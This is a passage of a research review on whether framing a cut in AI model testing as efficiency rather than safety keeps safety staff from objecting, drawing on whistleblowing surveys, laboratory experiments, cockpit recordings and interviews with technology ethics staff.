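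Three studies with 929 people in total tested this. The first measured how abstractly people tend to think about their work, such as whether they would describe analyzing a dataset as "identifying trends" (abstract) or "comparing numbers" (concrete). Participants wrote about loyalty or fairness and then judged survey answers from a fellow worker who had plainly lied. Overall, abstract thinkers were no more likely to report him, but among participants who had written about loyalty, those who thought more abstractly were somewhat more likely to report him.

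In the second study, the researchers told participants that a fellow worker had done a careless job either 24 hours or 12 months earlier, on the theory that distant events make people think more abstractly. Among participants who had written about loyalty, reporting was higher for the older offense (5.09 against 4.44 on a seven-point scale). Among those who had written about fairness, it was lower for the older offense (4.76 against 5.41), which the researchers had not expected.

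The evidence for both differences is weak. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in one direction and so make it easier to reach statistical significance. With ordinary two-sided tests, neither difference would have been significant at the usual threshold. In the third study, a survey, abstract thinkers identified slightly more with humanity as a whole. Among people who valued loyalty highly, this identification was associated with greater approval of whistleblowing.

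The unexpected result suggests that encouraging safety staff to think more abstractly might reduce the urge to report among those who object out of fairness, for example because they believe the rules should apply to every launch. Van Houwelingen and colleagues also note that earlier research on abstract thinking and moral judgment has produced conflicting results.

A business frame makes people think more concretely, and concrete thinking makes people who feel loyal less likely to report a colleague. Together, these findings suggest that a business frame would make loyal people less likely to speak up, but nobody has tested this in a single study. The first finding comes from students who had described a picture of money, and the second from online workers who had written essays about loyalty.

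Even if both links are real, the combined effect may be tiny. Suppose, as a guess, an efficiency frame lowers abstract thinking by 0.4 standard deviations. In the first whistleblowing study, among people who had loyalty in mind, a difference of one standard deviation in abstract thinking went with a difference of 0.16 standard deviations in reporting. The product is about 0.06 standard deviations, and an experiment would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. If the turnaround memo does keep many people from objecting, it probably does so mainly in some other way.

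### Speaking up about a weak plank

The plank experiments by Noort and colleagues recorded what people said when they thought that someone might get hurt. Their first version, with 129 participants, also tested whether information about danger makes a difference. Participants believed they had come for a study of creativity. They thought up uses for a plank and some blocks of wood, and then tried out the ideas of a supposed previous participant, one of which was a bench. For half of them, the written instructions said that the plank could carry at most 45 kilograms, and a broken plank lay in the room. (The plank could really hold at least 125 kilograms.)

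Of the people who received the warning, 40 percent spoke up before anyone sat on the bench, compared with 20 percent of those who did not receive it. But of the 50 people who were warned and whose own estimates implied the plank would break, 29 said nothing.

This suggests that people object more when a danger is stated, as in the risk memo's warning that a one-week test will probably miss things. But stating the danger does not seem to be enough, since more than half of those who should have expected the plank to break still kept quiet. In the last version, where the assistant walked across the plank, 26 of the 51 people who felt concerned spoke up. The 25 who kept quiet were more worried about seeming like troublemakers and about making mistakes.

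In the second version, the researchers also varied whether the assistant signaled that objections would be unwelcome. This made no significant difference, but with 69 participants they could easily have missed a fairly large effect.

These experiments don't show whether a frame affects speaking up. The assistant told all participants that they would judge the ideas for "feasibility" and "creativity", so no group heard the task described as a matter of safety. A researcher could test this by changing that sentence for half the participants and keeping everything else the same.

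The danger was also unusually simple. Participants could see the plank, the person about to sit on it and when it would be too late. The harm from a skipped test of an AI model might come months later, to people the tester will never meet. However, the participants were mostly students with no responsibility for the plank, whereas a safety specialist has a professional duty to speak up. These differences would affect the rate of objection in opposite ways, so the rates are weak evidence of how often safety staff would object.

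### How far to trust the frame experiments

The samples are the most obvious weakness. Four of the five studies in *It's Just Business* used people recruited online, and the other used students who took part for course credit. None of the participants risked losing a job or a colleague's goodwill. The money was also imaginary, though research comparing real and imaginary payments in such games has been inconclusive.

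Results from artificial settings can still be useful. Kopelman and colleagues cite a comparison across several research fields in which laboratory and field studies generally found effects of similar size. But they also report that groups cooperate more when their members can talk. Participants in the frame experiments decided alone, whereas a safety team usually discusses a memo before replying, and one person who mentions the danger may be enough to make the others see it.

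A more serious problem is that understating the pot differs from staying silent. A participant who understates the pot makes a false statement and gains something, even if only in imagination, while a tester who says nothing about the turnaround memo states nothing false and gains little. Making people greedier with $87 would therefore not necessarily make them less likely to object.

Replication is a problem mainly for the second study, because research using reminders such as pictures of money and the Ten Commandments has a poor replication record. *Seeing Green* (Kouchaki et al., 2013) reported that reminders of money lead people to adopt a business frame and behave less ethically. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated a different money experiment with more than 6,000 people and found that a background picture of money had no detectable effect.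 However, that experiment measured support for the existing social system, not honesty.

*The Dishonesty of Honest People* (Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008) found that people cheated less on a test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments than after recalling books they had read. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) coordinated 25 repetitions of the experiment, with 5,786 people in total, and found no such reduction.

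Describing a picture for a minute differs somewhat from both of these tasks, so the failures do not refute the second study. But they make it more likely that its marginal effect on lying was due to chance. The other studies used commercials or written exercises, which are less subtle, so their effects do not depend on whether a picture can change behavior. However, no independent team appears to have published a replication of them.

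The experiments make it fairly plausible that drawing attention to ethics or to other people changes how some people behave. They give much weaker evidence that business language makes people behave worse than they otherwise would, and no direct evidence that it makes safety staff keep quiet.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would give professional safety reviewers identical files on a proposed cut in testing, including the schedule, test results and list of known gaps. Only the framing of the covering memo would differ. The two memos invented earlier would not work because they contain different facts, so it would be unclear whether the facts or the framing had changed the reviewers' responses.

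Raymond and Cason (2009) described the same decision in environmental and neutral terms. In the environmental version, participants imagined that they managed power plants and could buy permits to pollute. In the neutral version, they traded "coupons" and chose a "number". Raymond and Cason (2011) used both frames with 328 participants and also varied the chance of an inspection, which makes it possible to check whether wording matters more when inspection is less likely. Their experiment concerned honest reporting, so the missing experiment on objections would have to replace the report with a chance to object.

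The experiment would also need a third memo that announces the cut in a neutral sentence. Without it, researchers could not tell whether the efficiency frame suppresses objections or the safety frame encourages them. The results from the $87 game suggest the neutral and efficiency memos would produce about the same number of objections. If safety specialists instead think about danger by default, the neutral memo should produce about as many objections as the safety memo.

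Reviewers should reply in their own words, and people who do not know which memo each reviewer received should count the objections. A questionnaire that asked "Do you have safety concerns?" would reveal what the experiment is testing. The private list of worries suggested earlier could also distort the results if everyone wrote it first, because writing it might prompt thoughts that the efficiency memo had suppressed. Only a random half of the reviewers should therefore write one before replying.

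More objections would not necessarily be an improvement, because a memo might only make reviewers more cautious. To tell the difference, the researchers would need some files in which the cut is dangerous and others in which the tests really are duplicates. A good memo would lead reviewers to object to the first kind and accept the second.

The greatest practical difficulty is finding enough reviewers. Suppose 50 percent would object after the safety memo and 35 percent after the efficiency memo. Researchers would need about 170 people per memo to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. If 40 percent would object after the efficiency memo, they would need nearly 390. Few companies employ that many safety reviewers. Researchers could recruit from several companies or give each reviewer several files, each with a randomly chosen memo, though reviewers might then notice the pattern.

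People who know they are in a study may also look harder for danger than usual. A company could avoid this by running the experiment within its routine safety reviews. If it sends out dozens of review requests a month, it could randomly vary the opening sentence of the less important ones and count the objections. Every reviewer would still need the full facts, and a second team would need to check any request that drew no objection, because the experiment could otherwise let a danger through.

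## Surveys and recordings of people who noticed a problem

Unlike the participants in the experiments, the people in surveys and recordings risked their careers or even their lives, but researchers did not randomly assign them a frame. Most of these studies leave out people who never noticed a problem, so they show more about why people speak up than about why they notice problems.

### Federal employees who saw waste or lawbreaking

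In 2010 the US Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that safeguards fair treatment in the federal civil service, sent a questionnaire to 71,970 federal employees, and 42,020 responded. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) used the answers to compare employees who reported wrongdoing with employees who kept quiet.

In the previous year, 3,770 of the employees had seen illegal or wasteful activity or obtained direct evidence of it. Of these, 1,764 had reported it to someone who could act, such as a supervisor, an inspector general or a member of Congress, and 1,312 had not reported it. The researchers left out 93 people who did not answer this question and 601 who had told only family, friends, co-workers or someone they did not identify. A tester who complains about the turnaround memo at lunch but never replies to the manager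 would be counted among those 601.

Most of the 3,770 people had seen waste. Only 4 percent, about 150, named a danger to public health or safety as the most serious problem they had seen, so the results are mainly about misspent money.

Dungan and colleagues condensed the questionnaire into 14 factors, each an average of three to seven related questions. They estimated how strongly each factor predicted reporting, holding the other 13 constant. An odds ratio of 1.32 means the odds of reporting rise by 32 percent for each additional point on the answer scale, and a ratio below 1 means they fall. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

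| Factor | Subject of the questions | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | Serving the public, defending other people's rights | 1.32* |
| Knowledge of reporting bodies | What bodies such as the inspector general do with reports | 1.16* |
| Organizational fairness | Fair treatment and hiring | 1.13* |
| Job barriers | Colleagues, managers or rules that hinder good work | 1.11* |
| Job satisfaction | Motivation, resources, challenging work | 1.07 |
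| Job benefits | Importance of bonuses, promotion and perks | 1.05 |
| Fear of reprisal | Losing promotions, awards or managers' goodwill | 1.00 |
| Training | Lessons in how to report and what rights one has | 1.00 |
| Satisfaction with leaders | Supervisors' feedback, opinion of senior managers | 0.98 |
| Recognition | Rewards for good performance | 0.96 |
| Organizational efficiency | Good use of staff, action on poor performers | 0.92 |
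| Loyalty | Harming colleagues or the agency, seeming disloyal | 0.88* |
| Importance of protections | Wanting anonymity and protection from reprisal | 0.85* |
| Doubts | Whether the problem is serious enough and the proof sufficient | 0.83* |

In this comparison, 57 percent of people had reported. Scoring one point higher on concern for others would raise a typical employee's chance of reporting to about 64 percent, while scoring one point higher on loyalty would lower it to about 54 percent. Knowing what the reporting bodies do affected whether people reported, but training did not, perhaps because training helps only when people remember it.

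Organizational factors were better at predicting where people reported. Of the 1,764 who reported, 1,405 did so only within their agency and 359 went to an outside body. Each point of perceived fairness raised the odds of staying inside by 17 percent, and each point of training raised them by 12 percent, while concern for others and loyalty had no clear effect. Employees' values may determine whether they report, while their trust in the agency and knowledge of its procedures determine whom they tell. But 272 of the 359 had also reported internally. If they reported internally first, as whistleblowers usually do, some may have come to think their agency unfair because it ignored them.

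### Fear and loyalty overlap

Fear of reprisal had an odds ratio of 1.00 with loyalty and the other factors held constant, but fear may still keep people quiet. It correlated with loyalty at 0.67, and the loyalty questions covered worries about damaging relationships with co-workers and seeming disloyal, which many people would call fear. Employees who cared most about anonymity and protection also reported less often.

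Dungan and colleagues then surveyed 150 employed people online. They asked one question about each factor before asking participants how likely they were to report unethical behavior at work, so that nobody could adjust their stated values to fit an answer about reporting. Only concern for others and loyalty clearly predicted willingness to report. The sample was too small to rule out modest effects of the other 12 factors, and an early question mentioned the rights of whistleblowers, so some participants may have guessed the subject.

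The same people did badly at guessing what makes their colleagues report. They ranked protection from reprisal, fear of reprisal and organizational fairness at the top of the 14 factors, concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh. Dungan told Chicago Booth Review, a business school magazine, that organizations make a similar mistake when they focus on increasing the benefits of whistleblowing and ignore people's moral concerns. But because fear and loyalty overlap so much, the participants' guesses may have been better than they look.

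### A description that leaves out the public

If concern for outsiders leads people to report problems, they should be less likely to report when a description leaves outsiders out. The turnaround memo mentions two idle teams but nobody who will use the model, so it appeals to a tester's loyalty without reminding her of the people she might protect. The laboratory work on fairness and loyalty also suggests that this kind of omission makes reporting less likely.

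The federal survey cannot show that this happens, because employees answered all the questions at once, after they had reported or kept quiet. Someone who reported a crooked contractor may now think of herself as a person who stands up for others, in which case the reporting caused the concern.

The survey also measured how much people care about the public in general, which one memo is unlikely to change. But a memo might change whether a tester thinks about the public before Thursday. If the turnaround memo made her act like someone who scores a full point lower on concern for others, which is a generous estimate of its effect, the survey's figures imply that her chance of reporting would fall from 57 to about 50 percent. That is a noticeable drop, but most of the people who would have reported still would.

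A more basic difficulty is that the comparison includes only people who had noticed something. Bergemann and Aven (2023), who analyzed the same survey in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, point out that people can only report what they perceive as wrongdoing, and that their organization and the people around them may influence this perception. Another 34,463 employees said they had observed nothing. If a manager described a wasteful program so that it seemed normal, an employee who accepted the description would be among them, and the survey would miss this ethical fading.

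Bergemann and Aven also found that employees in close-knit work groups were less likely to report wrongdoing by a member of their group but more likely to report it by someone outside. The estimated chance of reporting a group member fell from 61 percent in the least cohesive groups to 48 percent in the most cohesive, while the chance of reporting an outsider rose from 42 to 59 percent. They found the same pattern in an experiment in which 294 workers read randomly assigned stories about a team and said whether they would report.

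Safety staff with a close-knit team of their own may be more willing to object to the product team's plans than a safety specialist who sits within the product team. A manager's wording could also matter, since calling everybody "the launch team" encourages safety staff to see the product team as their own group.

The two analyses of the survey give very different figures for how much of the wrongdoing took place in the observer's own work group. Dungan and colleagues report nearly 99 percent, while Bergemann and Aven report 51 percent. If the lower figure is right, the overall result for loyalty combines wrongdoing inside and outside the group, where attachment to the group has opposite effects, and it may understate both effects.

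### What employees say they withhold

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for their 2003 study, who had kept quiet about concerns including incompetent colleagues, flawed procedures, pay and ethical problems. Some felt unable to raise any concern with the people above them. The reason employees gave most often for staying quiet was fear that others would see them negatively, which could damage relationships they valued.

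This fear may depend partly on how a memo frames the decision. A tester who defends every test looks obstructive if she is answering the turnaround memo, but helpful if she is answering the risk memo. The interviews cannot test this. They also could not have revealed concerns that the framing kept employees from forming, because people can only explain their silence about problems they noticed.

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan's 2021 study, described earlier, linked speaking up to perceived impact and silence to feeling unsafe. It attributes speaking up to the motivation to pursue goals and silence to the motivation to avoid threats. The two were only weakly correlated, with differences in how often people speak up accounting for only about 2 percent of the differences in how much they withhold. A company that visibly acts on objections might therefore hear many more of them but still miss the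 ones that feel dangerous to raise.

### Warnings in the cockpit

*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) uses transcripts of cockpit and radio recordings from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Research assistants read 14,128 turns of conversation by captains, first officers and flight engineers, and marked every turn in which someone raised a possible danger. Crew members did so in all but two of the accidents, and on average in about 14 percent of the turns in a transcript.

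Complete silence is therefore rare before a crash, but crews did not necessarily say everything they should have. A single warning was enough for a crew to count as having spoken up, and even "Lot of birds here" counted as a warning. A first officer could mention the weather but keep quiet about the captain's flying. Noort and colleagues did not classify the absence of a warning as silence, because they could not tell from a transcript whether anybody was worried. They checked agreement between coders on only two transcripts, and it was reasonable (0.62, where 1 is perfect).

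The sample also contains only accidents, so it leaves out flights that landed safely because a warning worked. The study therefore cannot show how often speaking up prevents a crash.

The assistants also scored how others responded within the next three turns: −1 for disagreeing, 0 for ignoring the warning, 1 for agreeing and 2 for acting at once. The 1,090 responses averaged 0.89. In 33 accidents the crew responded poorly at least twice, and they listened less well to junior members than to captains. But in 82 accidents, nearly half the total, the assistants recorded only good listening. Some of those warnings came too late, and others concerned faults the crew could not fix. One first officer said repeatedly that the engines were failing, and the crew understood him, but the engines had already taken in ice.

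In the early 1980s airlines began to train crews to speak up and to listen, an approach called crew resource management. In accidents after 1981, crews listened better but raised fewer warnings. Noort and colleagues suggest that crews don't need to repeat a warning when the captain responds the first time. Or the training may have prevented accidents on the flights where it worked best, which would have kept those flights out of the sample. A company should therefore not assume that a drop in objections means its staff have become more afraid.

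The researchers also scored each airline's country for power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power as normal. A 50-point increase on this scale made junior crew members about a third less likely to voice a concern. Captains in high-scoring countries were not clearly worse listeners, so juniors there seem to have held back for some other reason.

### Warnings that listeners miss

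A listener can hear a warning and still miss its point. Pandolfo and colleagues examined responses to 172 warnings in 45 crashes and near misses. A third of these incidents killed someone, a third only damaged an aircraft, and a third did neither. They distinguished six kinds of response:

- **Implementing:** agreeing and acting on the warning.
- **Declining:** considering the warning but not doing what the speaker asks, because it is mistaken or impossible.
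- **Questioning:** asking what the speaker said or meant.
- **Elaborating:** adding information and working out what is wrong.
- **Dismissing:** ignoring the warning or brushing it aside.
- **Token listening:** agreeing aloud without acting accordingly. One pilot confirmed that he was climbing while his plane descended toward mountains, which it then hit.

The first four engage with the warning. Dismissing and token listening were rare on flight decks, but token listening is probably easier in an office, where a manager can thank a tester for raising an important point without changing the schedule.

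The way people phrase a concern can affect the response. In a 2017 near miss, the crew of Air Canada flight 759 lined up to land on a taxiway where four aircraft were waiting. They told the controller that they could see lights on the runway and asked him to confirm that they were cleared to land. He confirmed it and said that nobody else was on the runway, which was true but did not explain the lights. The crew had phrased a safety concern as a question about permission, and he answered the question about permission. A pilot on the taxiway then called out that the plane was heading for it, and the controller told the crew to abort the landing. Similarly, a tester who asks whether one week of testing "is approved" could be told that it is, without learning whether one week is enough.

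In 1999, a United Airlines crew got lost in fog and ended up at the edge of an active runway. They tried to report their position, but the controller cleared a cargo plane for takeoff, and it passed close over their heads. When they tried again, she replied, "standby please don't talk I have other things I need to do". She then cleared a US Airways plane, but its crew refused to move until someone found out where the United plane was. The United crew had warned her several times without success, but the refusal worked because it stopped the traffic she was trying to keep moving.

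Researchers have only recently found a consistent way to measure how people respond when someone speaks up about safety. *Safety listening in organizations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) found 36 terms and definitions for safety listening, which typically described listeners' motives. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (2025), by the same researchers, describes a coding manual based on their six categories of response. Coders who used it on 110 transcripts agreed well (at least 0.73, where 1 is perfect). Pandolfo's later analysis of 412 incidents, in *Safety listening* (2025), found that listening helped crews regain an accurate picture of their situation, which made the incidents less severe. A company could use similar categories to review how managers respond to objections in its launch meetings.

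### How much silence fear and futility explain

Fear and the belief that speaking up is futile probably explain much of the silence among people who have noticed a problem. Both are among the main reasons employees give in interviews, and junior pilots spoke up less in more deferential countries even when their own lives were at risk. A new memo would not change a country's attitude to authority or make up for years of ignored objections.

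But fear and a sense of futility can only silence people who have a concern. In the first plank study described earlier, two-thirds of the people who said nothing had no concerns. Nobody knows what the share is among safety staff. If it is large, framing could have a big effect that would not show up in surveys of people who noticed a problem. We can't infer much about safety staff from pilots, because a failing engine is hard to overlook, whereas the harm from a missing test may be invisible for months.

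The federal survey is also consistent with framing affecting whether people who notice a problem report it. Each additional point of doubt about whether the problem was serious enough, or the proof sufficient, lowered the odds of reporting by 17 percent. This doubt is distinct from fear and from the belief that reporting is futile. The turnaround memo seems likely to increase it, because the memo puts the burden of proof on the tester. The survey cannot show whether futility matters more than doubt, because none of the 14 factors includes the Board's question about whether employees believed that nothing would be done.

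Dungan and colleagues did not analyze any questions about how managers had described the activity. In a future survey, researchers could ask employees whether their managers had presented it mainly as a matter of cost, schedule or public safety, and compare how often each group reported it. Employees who had reported it might remember the description differently from those who had not, so the researchers would need to check the answers against the original memos.

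## Whether objections work better in moral or business language

A tester who objects to the turnaround memo can write that shorter testing could get people killed, or that it could lead to an expensive recall. Her choice may affect whether the manager acts and how her colleagues treat her afterwards. It also affects whether readers can tell that she is worried about people getting hurt.

### Selling an issue to managers

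Management scholars use the term issue selling for employees' attempts to get senior managers to attend to an issue. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford wrote an early paper on it in 1993. *Moves that matter* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 2001) examined 82 accounts of such attempts and concluded that it matters how sellers package an issue, whom they involve and when they raise it.

*Issue Selling in the Organization*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, uses accounts from 42 midlevel managers at a nonprofit hospital and defines an issue as any event, development or trend that could affect the hospital's performance. Under this definition, a danger to outsiders becomes an issue only when someone explains how it could affect the organization, and safety staff often have to explain this before anyone will discuss their concern.

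The success of an objection depends on more than its wording. Dutton, Ashford and colleagues asked middle managers what makes a situation favorable for raising a strategic issue, and the managers most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture. In *Pitching for social change*, Wickert and de Bakker studied managers who promote social responsibility to skeptical colleagues, and they emphasize the relationships between these managers and the colleagues they try to persuade. A tester whom the product manager already trusts can probably object more bluntly than a newcomer can.

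### Why moral words go missing

Many managers avoid moral language even when they have moral reasons. In *The Moral Muteness of Managers*, Bird and Waters (1989) attribute this to fears that moral talk will disturb harmony, make managers less effective and weaken their image as powerful people. They write that managers therefore talk as if they cared only about "organizational interests, practicality and economic good sense" (quoted in Molthan-Hill's later study, *The moral muteness of managers*).

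Bird and Waters also warn of a long-term harm they call moral amnesia, in which managers forget that business decisions have an ethical side. If they are right, ethical fading could come from years of tactful wording as well as from a single memo. A safety team that always describes its concerns as launch delays might eventually think of them that way.

Molthan-Hill interviewed 14 British and 17 German managers in food retail and energy between 2002 and 2004. The British managers presented themselves as morally neutral, while the Germans tended to use moral arguments about the environment and often gave them more weight than financial ones. The sample is too small to represent either country, but the contrast suggests that moral muteness is partly a custom that companies could change.

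In *Crafting social issues at work*, Sonenshein (2006) ran an experiment comparing people's private reasons for caring about an issue with the language they used to argue for it. MBA students chose a social issue that mattered to them and wrote down privately why they cared. Half then read about a company that embraced social responsibility, and half about one that avoided it. Each student then wrote a memo to persuade a boss, a peer or a subordinate at that company.

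In *From the Bottom Line of Our Hearts* (Conner, 2007), students gave more economic reasons and fewer values-based reasons in memos than in private statements. The shift was larger when they wrote to a boss or to the company that avoided social responsibility. Rice Business' *How Employees Shape The Companies That Help Reshape Society* gives the example of a human resources manager who wants to recruit a diverse workforce to make up for past discrimination. When she talks to her superiors, she is likely to argue instead that diverse staff would attract more customers.

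Every student had to write a memo, so the experiment does not show whether anyone would have preferred to say nothing. But it supports the earlier suggestion that framing a decision in terms of efficiency could change the content of objections as well as their number. The senior manager, who has the most power to stop a launch, would then receive the version of the objection that mentions danger least. Anyone who later searched the company's email for safety concerns would also find fewer than the staff had.

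### What persuades managers

People may avoid moral language partly because they think managers respond only to money. Mayer, Ashford and colleagues tested this belief with three field surveys and an experiment in *The money or the morals?* (2019). They concluded that moral language is the most influential kind, especially when employees connect it to the organization's values or mission.

In one survey, 141 working adults recalled a time they had raised a social issue with management. Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* reports that the issues included local charity, disaster relief, and gender and race at work. Employees reported more success with moral arguments when the issue fitted the organization's values. For example, managers at a water utility are easier to interest in clean drinking water than managers at a paper mill.

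Another survey covered 88 pairs of employees and managers. The employees reported which arguments they had used, and the managers rated how persuasive the employees had been and whether the organization had acted. This is better evidence, because people who feel strongly about a cause may overrate their own success. Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money* reports that managers devoted more time and money to an issue when the employee had used moral language that fitted the organization's mission, and that economic language or moral language alone was less effective. Mayer suggests there that a moral argument with no link to the company's values might backfire, because it highlights how far the issue is from the company's main business.

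The experiment is harder to interpret. In it, 170 adults imagined that they supervised an employee at a manufacturing company who proposed a green technology. They read economic and moral arguments for it and rated how persuasive the employee was. This time the economic argument did better than the moral one. Mayer and colleagues still count the experiment as support for their hypothesis about fit. The two results are compatible, because a link to the company's values can strengthen a moral argument that remains weaker than an economic one.

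Mayer suggests that participants answered as they thought a manager should. Another possible explanation is that this was the only one of the four studies in which the researchers, rather than the employees, chose the words. In the surveys, employees may have saved their moral arguments for managers they knew to be sympathetic, which would make those arguments look more persuasive than they are.

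The benefit of fit may also be modest. In the conference talk *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?*, Mayer (2016) summarized five studies in which the business case had no effect and the moral case sometimes helped. His chart of the results spans only one point on the rating scale, from 5 to 6. In three other studies, of why companies say they value diversity, the business case worked better on white male managers and the moral case worked better on women and members of minorities, so the best wording may depend on who reads it.

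Mayer and colleagues also studied why moral language works when it fits. Managers seemed to respond because they expected to feel guilty if they did nothing, not because the argument inspired them. This presumably works only on managers who take the company's stated values at least somewhat seriously.

Applying these findings to safety objections requires considerable extrapolation. The employees in the surveys mostly wanted their company to add something, such as a donation, and a manager can agree to a small donation without disrupting anyone's plans. A tester who objects to a launch wants the company to give up something, often something that other people's targets depend on. On the other hand, managers may feel guiltier about harm that their own product causes than about failing to relieve a distant drought, and nobody knows which difference matters more.

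### How colleagues treat the objector

Wording that persuades a manager may still make colleagues like the speaker less. *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?* (Wellman, Mayer and colleagues, 2016) studied reactions to moral objection, defined as speaking or acting against a morally questionable practice or refusing to take part in it. The researchers expected people to resent objections from low-ranking colleagues more than those from senior ones, because people expect leaders to take stands and subordinates to go along.

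They ran three experiments:

- In the first, 239 working adults remembered a colleague's unethical behavior that they had not challenged themselves. They then rated another colleague who either had or had not taken action.
- In the second, 186 employees completed a hiring exercise that portrayed a woman and a Black man through negative stereotypes. They then read about an earlier participant who had either completed the exercise or refused because it was biased.
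- In the third, 134 students worked on a business case with what they thought was an online team. The case was about a company that wanted to sell handmade rugs. In some groups a teammate refused to finish because child labor might be involved.

Participants rated how warm the other person seemed on a seven-point scale, where higher means warmer.

| Experiment | Junior, went along | Junior, objected | Senior, went along | Senior, objected |
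|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered colleague | 4.63 | 4.10 | 4.00 | 4.43 |
| Hiring exercise | 5.06 | 3.16 | 4.75 | 3.62 |
| Rug company | 5.56 | 3.82 | 5.61 | 4.70 |

In all three experiments, junior people who objected seemed colder than those who went along, although in the first this depended on a statistical adjustment for how well the participant got on with the colleague. Objecting made less difference to how warm senior people seemed, and in the first experiment it made them seem warmer.

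The students in the rug experiment also wrote feedback to their teammate. On a five-point scale of negativity, the feedback averaged 3.48 for junior objectors and 1.47 for junior members who went along. One student called the refusal "quite selfish", while another told the objector, "I deeply respect you".

The objectors probably incurred part of this penalty by letting their team down. In the last two experiments, they refused to do a task as well as criticizing it, and in the rug experiment the best team was to receive $50 per member. A tester who writes a critical reply but keeps testing may annoy people less. The experiments cannot show whether a business argument would have protected the objector, because they compared objecting with going along and all the objections were moral.

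Safety staff may be punished less than others for objecting, because colleagues expect them to object. Wellman and colleagues also tested people who had expertise instead of rank, and found a similar but weaker pattern. A biologist with no subordinates would therefore have some protection when she objects on a question of biology. Framing the decision in terms of efficiency could remove that protection by making the question one of scheduling rather than biology.

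Colleagues can also admire an objector. *Promotive and Prohibitive Ethical Voice* (Chen and Treviño, 2022) applies the distinction between promotive and prohibitive voice to moral statements. Someone who opposes selling a harmful product can say that the company should not sell dangerous products (prohibitive) or that it could care more for its customers by selling healthier ones (promotive).

In a survey and two experiments, promotive statements inspired admiration, and people who felt it were more likely to support the speaker aloud. Prohibitive statements sometimes made colleagues feel threatened, since listeners may suspect that the speaker is judging them too, and colleagues who felt threatened gave less support. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, prohibitive statements also inspired admiration, which increased support.

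Safety staff often need to say no, and the promotive version may not do that, even though it sounds like the obvious choice. If the tester writes that the company could lead the industry in careful testing, her colleagues may approve, but the manager can agree with her and still launch after one week.

### Ethics staff at technology companies

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mainly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Most of the product teams they worked with were friendly, and one interviewee said that everyone was happy to help. But the ethics staff usually lacked the authority to require changes, and executives had little reason to back them when their advice would delay a launch. This resembles the token listening described earlier.

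Kate's solution was to avoid moral words, which she considered loaded. "I very rarely say 'fairness' or 'ethics'", she told the researchers. Instead, she offered to help teams make a better product, which in her experience everyone could support. This is an example of Sonenshein's finding in a real workplace, though it is only Kate's own account of what works.

An intern called James had to express concerns in financial terms. His team looked for evidence that a platform would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. The evidence had to be concrete enough to predict what would happen, and he saw none during his internship. Without it, the company kept pursuing user engagement, the platform's main metric.

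James also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships ethics staff had built with product teams, and Wickert and de Bakker credit such relationships with winning over skeptics.

When a company has no procedure for stopping a launch, employees who try to stop one take the risk themselves. Sam, who had left a large company for a nonprofit, said that being loud about "putting more brakes on it" was risky. Dave, who had started the ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to be the one who would discover a problem just before or after a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Many interviewees cited AI researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as evidence of the danger, particularly for people from marginalized groups.

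*Owning Ethics* (2019), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, connects such problems to beliefs common in the industry. In Ali and colleagues' summary, these are faith in technological solutions, meritocracy and market fundamentalism, all of which conflict with the work of employees responsible for ethics. This may explain why changing the vocabulary helps less than Kate's experience suggests. A manager who believes the market will punish bad products has little reason to delay one, even if a tester describes the flaw tactfully.

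The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or legal advice. People with grievances may have been more willing to talk, while those with the most to lose may have refused, so the interviews could overstate or understate the risk. The interviewees also discussed fairness more than catastrophic dangers, and worked for companies with roughly 6,000 employees or more. A safety team that can block a release at a smaller AI company could have a very different experience.

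One of the few interviews with someone outside ethics work supports their account. Siva, a director at a large technology company, said that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticized the algorithms in his part of the company for racial bias. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

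### What a translation loses

Translating a concern into business language changes what counts as solving it. Suppose the tester worries that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. She can translate that worry into business language in at least three ways.

Framing the concern as a metric turns it into a score, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that when he recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers wanted to know the threshold: "Is it 80%? 85%?" Once the model reaches the threshold, the team can treat the matter as closed, even if the risk remains. A 99 percent refusal rate may not be enough to prevent harm, because someone who can try a thousand times may need only one answer.

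If staff describe a safety concern as a launch risk, it becomes the chance that a late discovery will delay the release. A manager can reduce that chance by testing earlier, which would help safety. But the manager can also reduce it by testing less, because a team that looks for fewer problems will find fewer before the launch.

If safety staff describe the danger from the weapon as a threat to the company's reputation, their objection becomes one about bad publicity. A good response to the press might then seem like a solution, although it would protect nobody from the weapon. Harm that nobody could trace to the model would not count.

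A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a cost argument can leave out. Suppose three more weeks of testing would cost $6 million in delayed sales, and withdrawing a dangerous model after release would cost $40 million. The testing pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of a withdrawal by at least 15 percentage points (6 divided by 40). If a tester thinks it would lower the chance by 5 points, the reduction is worth only $2 million to the company, so her cost argument fails.

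If each failure that led to a withdrawal also killed 100 people, the extra testing would save five lives on average (5 percent of 100). Even if the company valued each life at only $5 million, the benefit of testing would rise from $2 million to $27 million, well above the cost of the delay. The first calculation was arithmetically correct, but it left out the people who might die because the company would not have to pay for their deaths.

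### One concern, three messages

Suppose the one-week plan would drop a test in which specialists spend weeks trying to get dangerous biological advice out of the model through long conversations. The tester could object in moral terms:

> I think it would be wrong to release this model without the long-conversation test. If it helps someone make a weapon, people who never agreed to take that risk could die.

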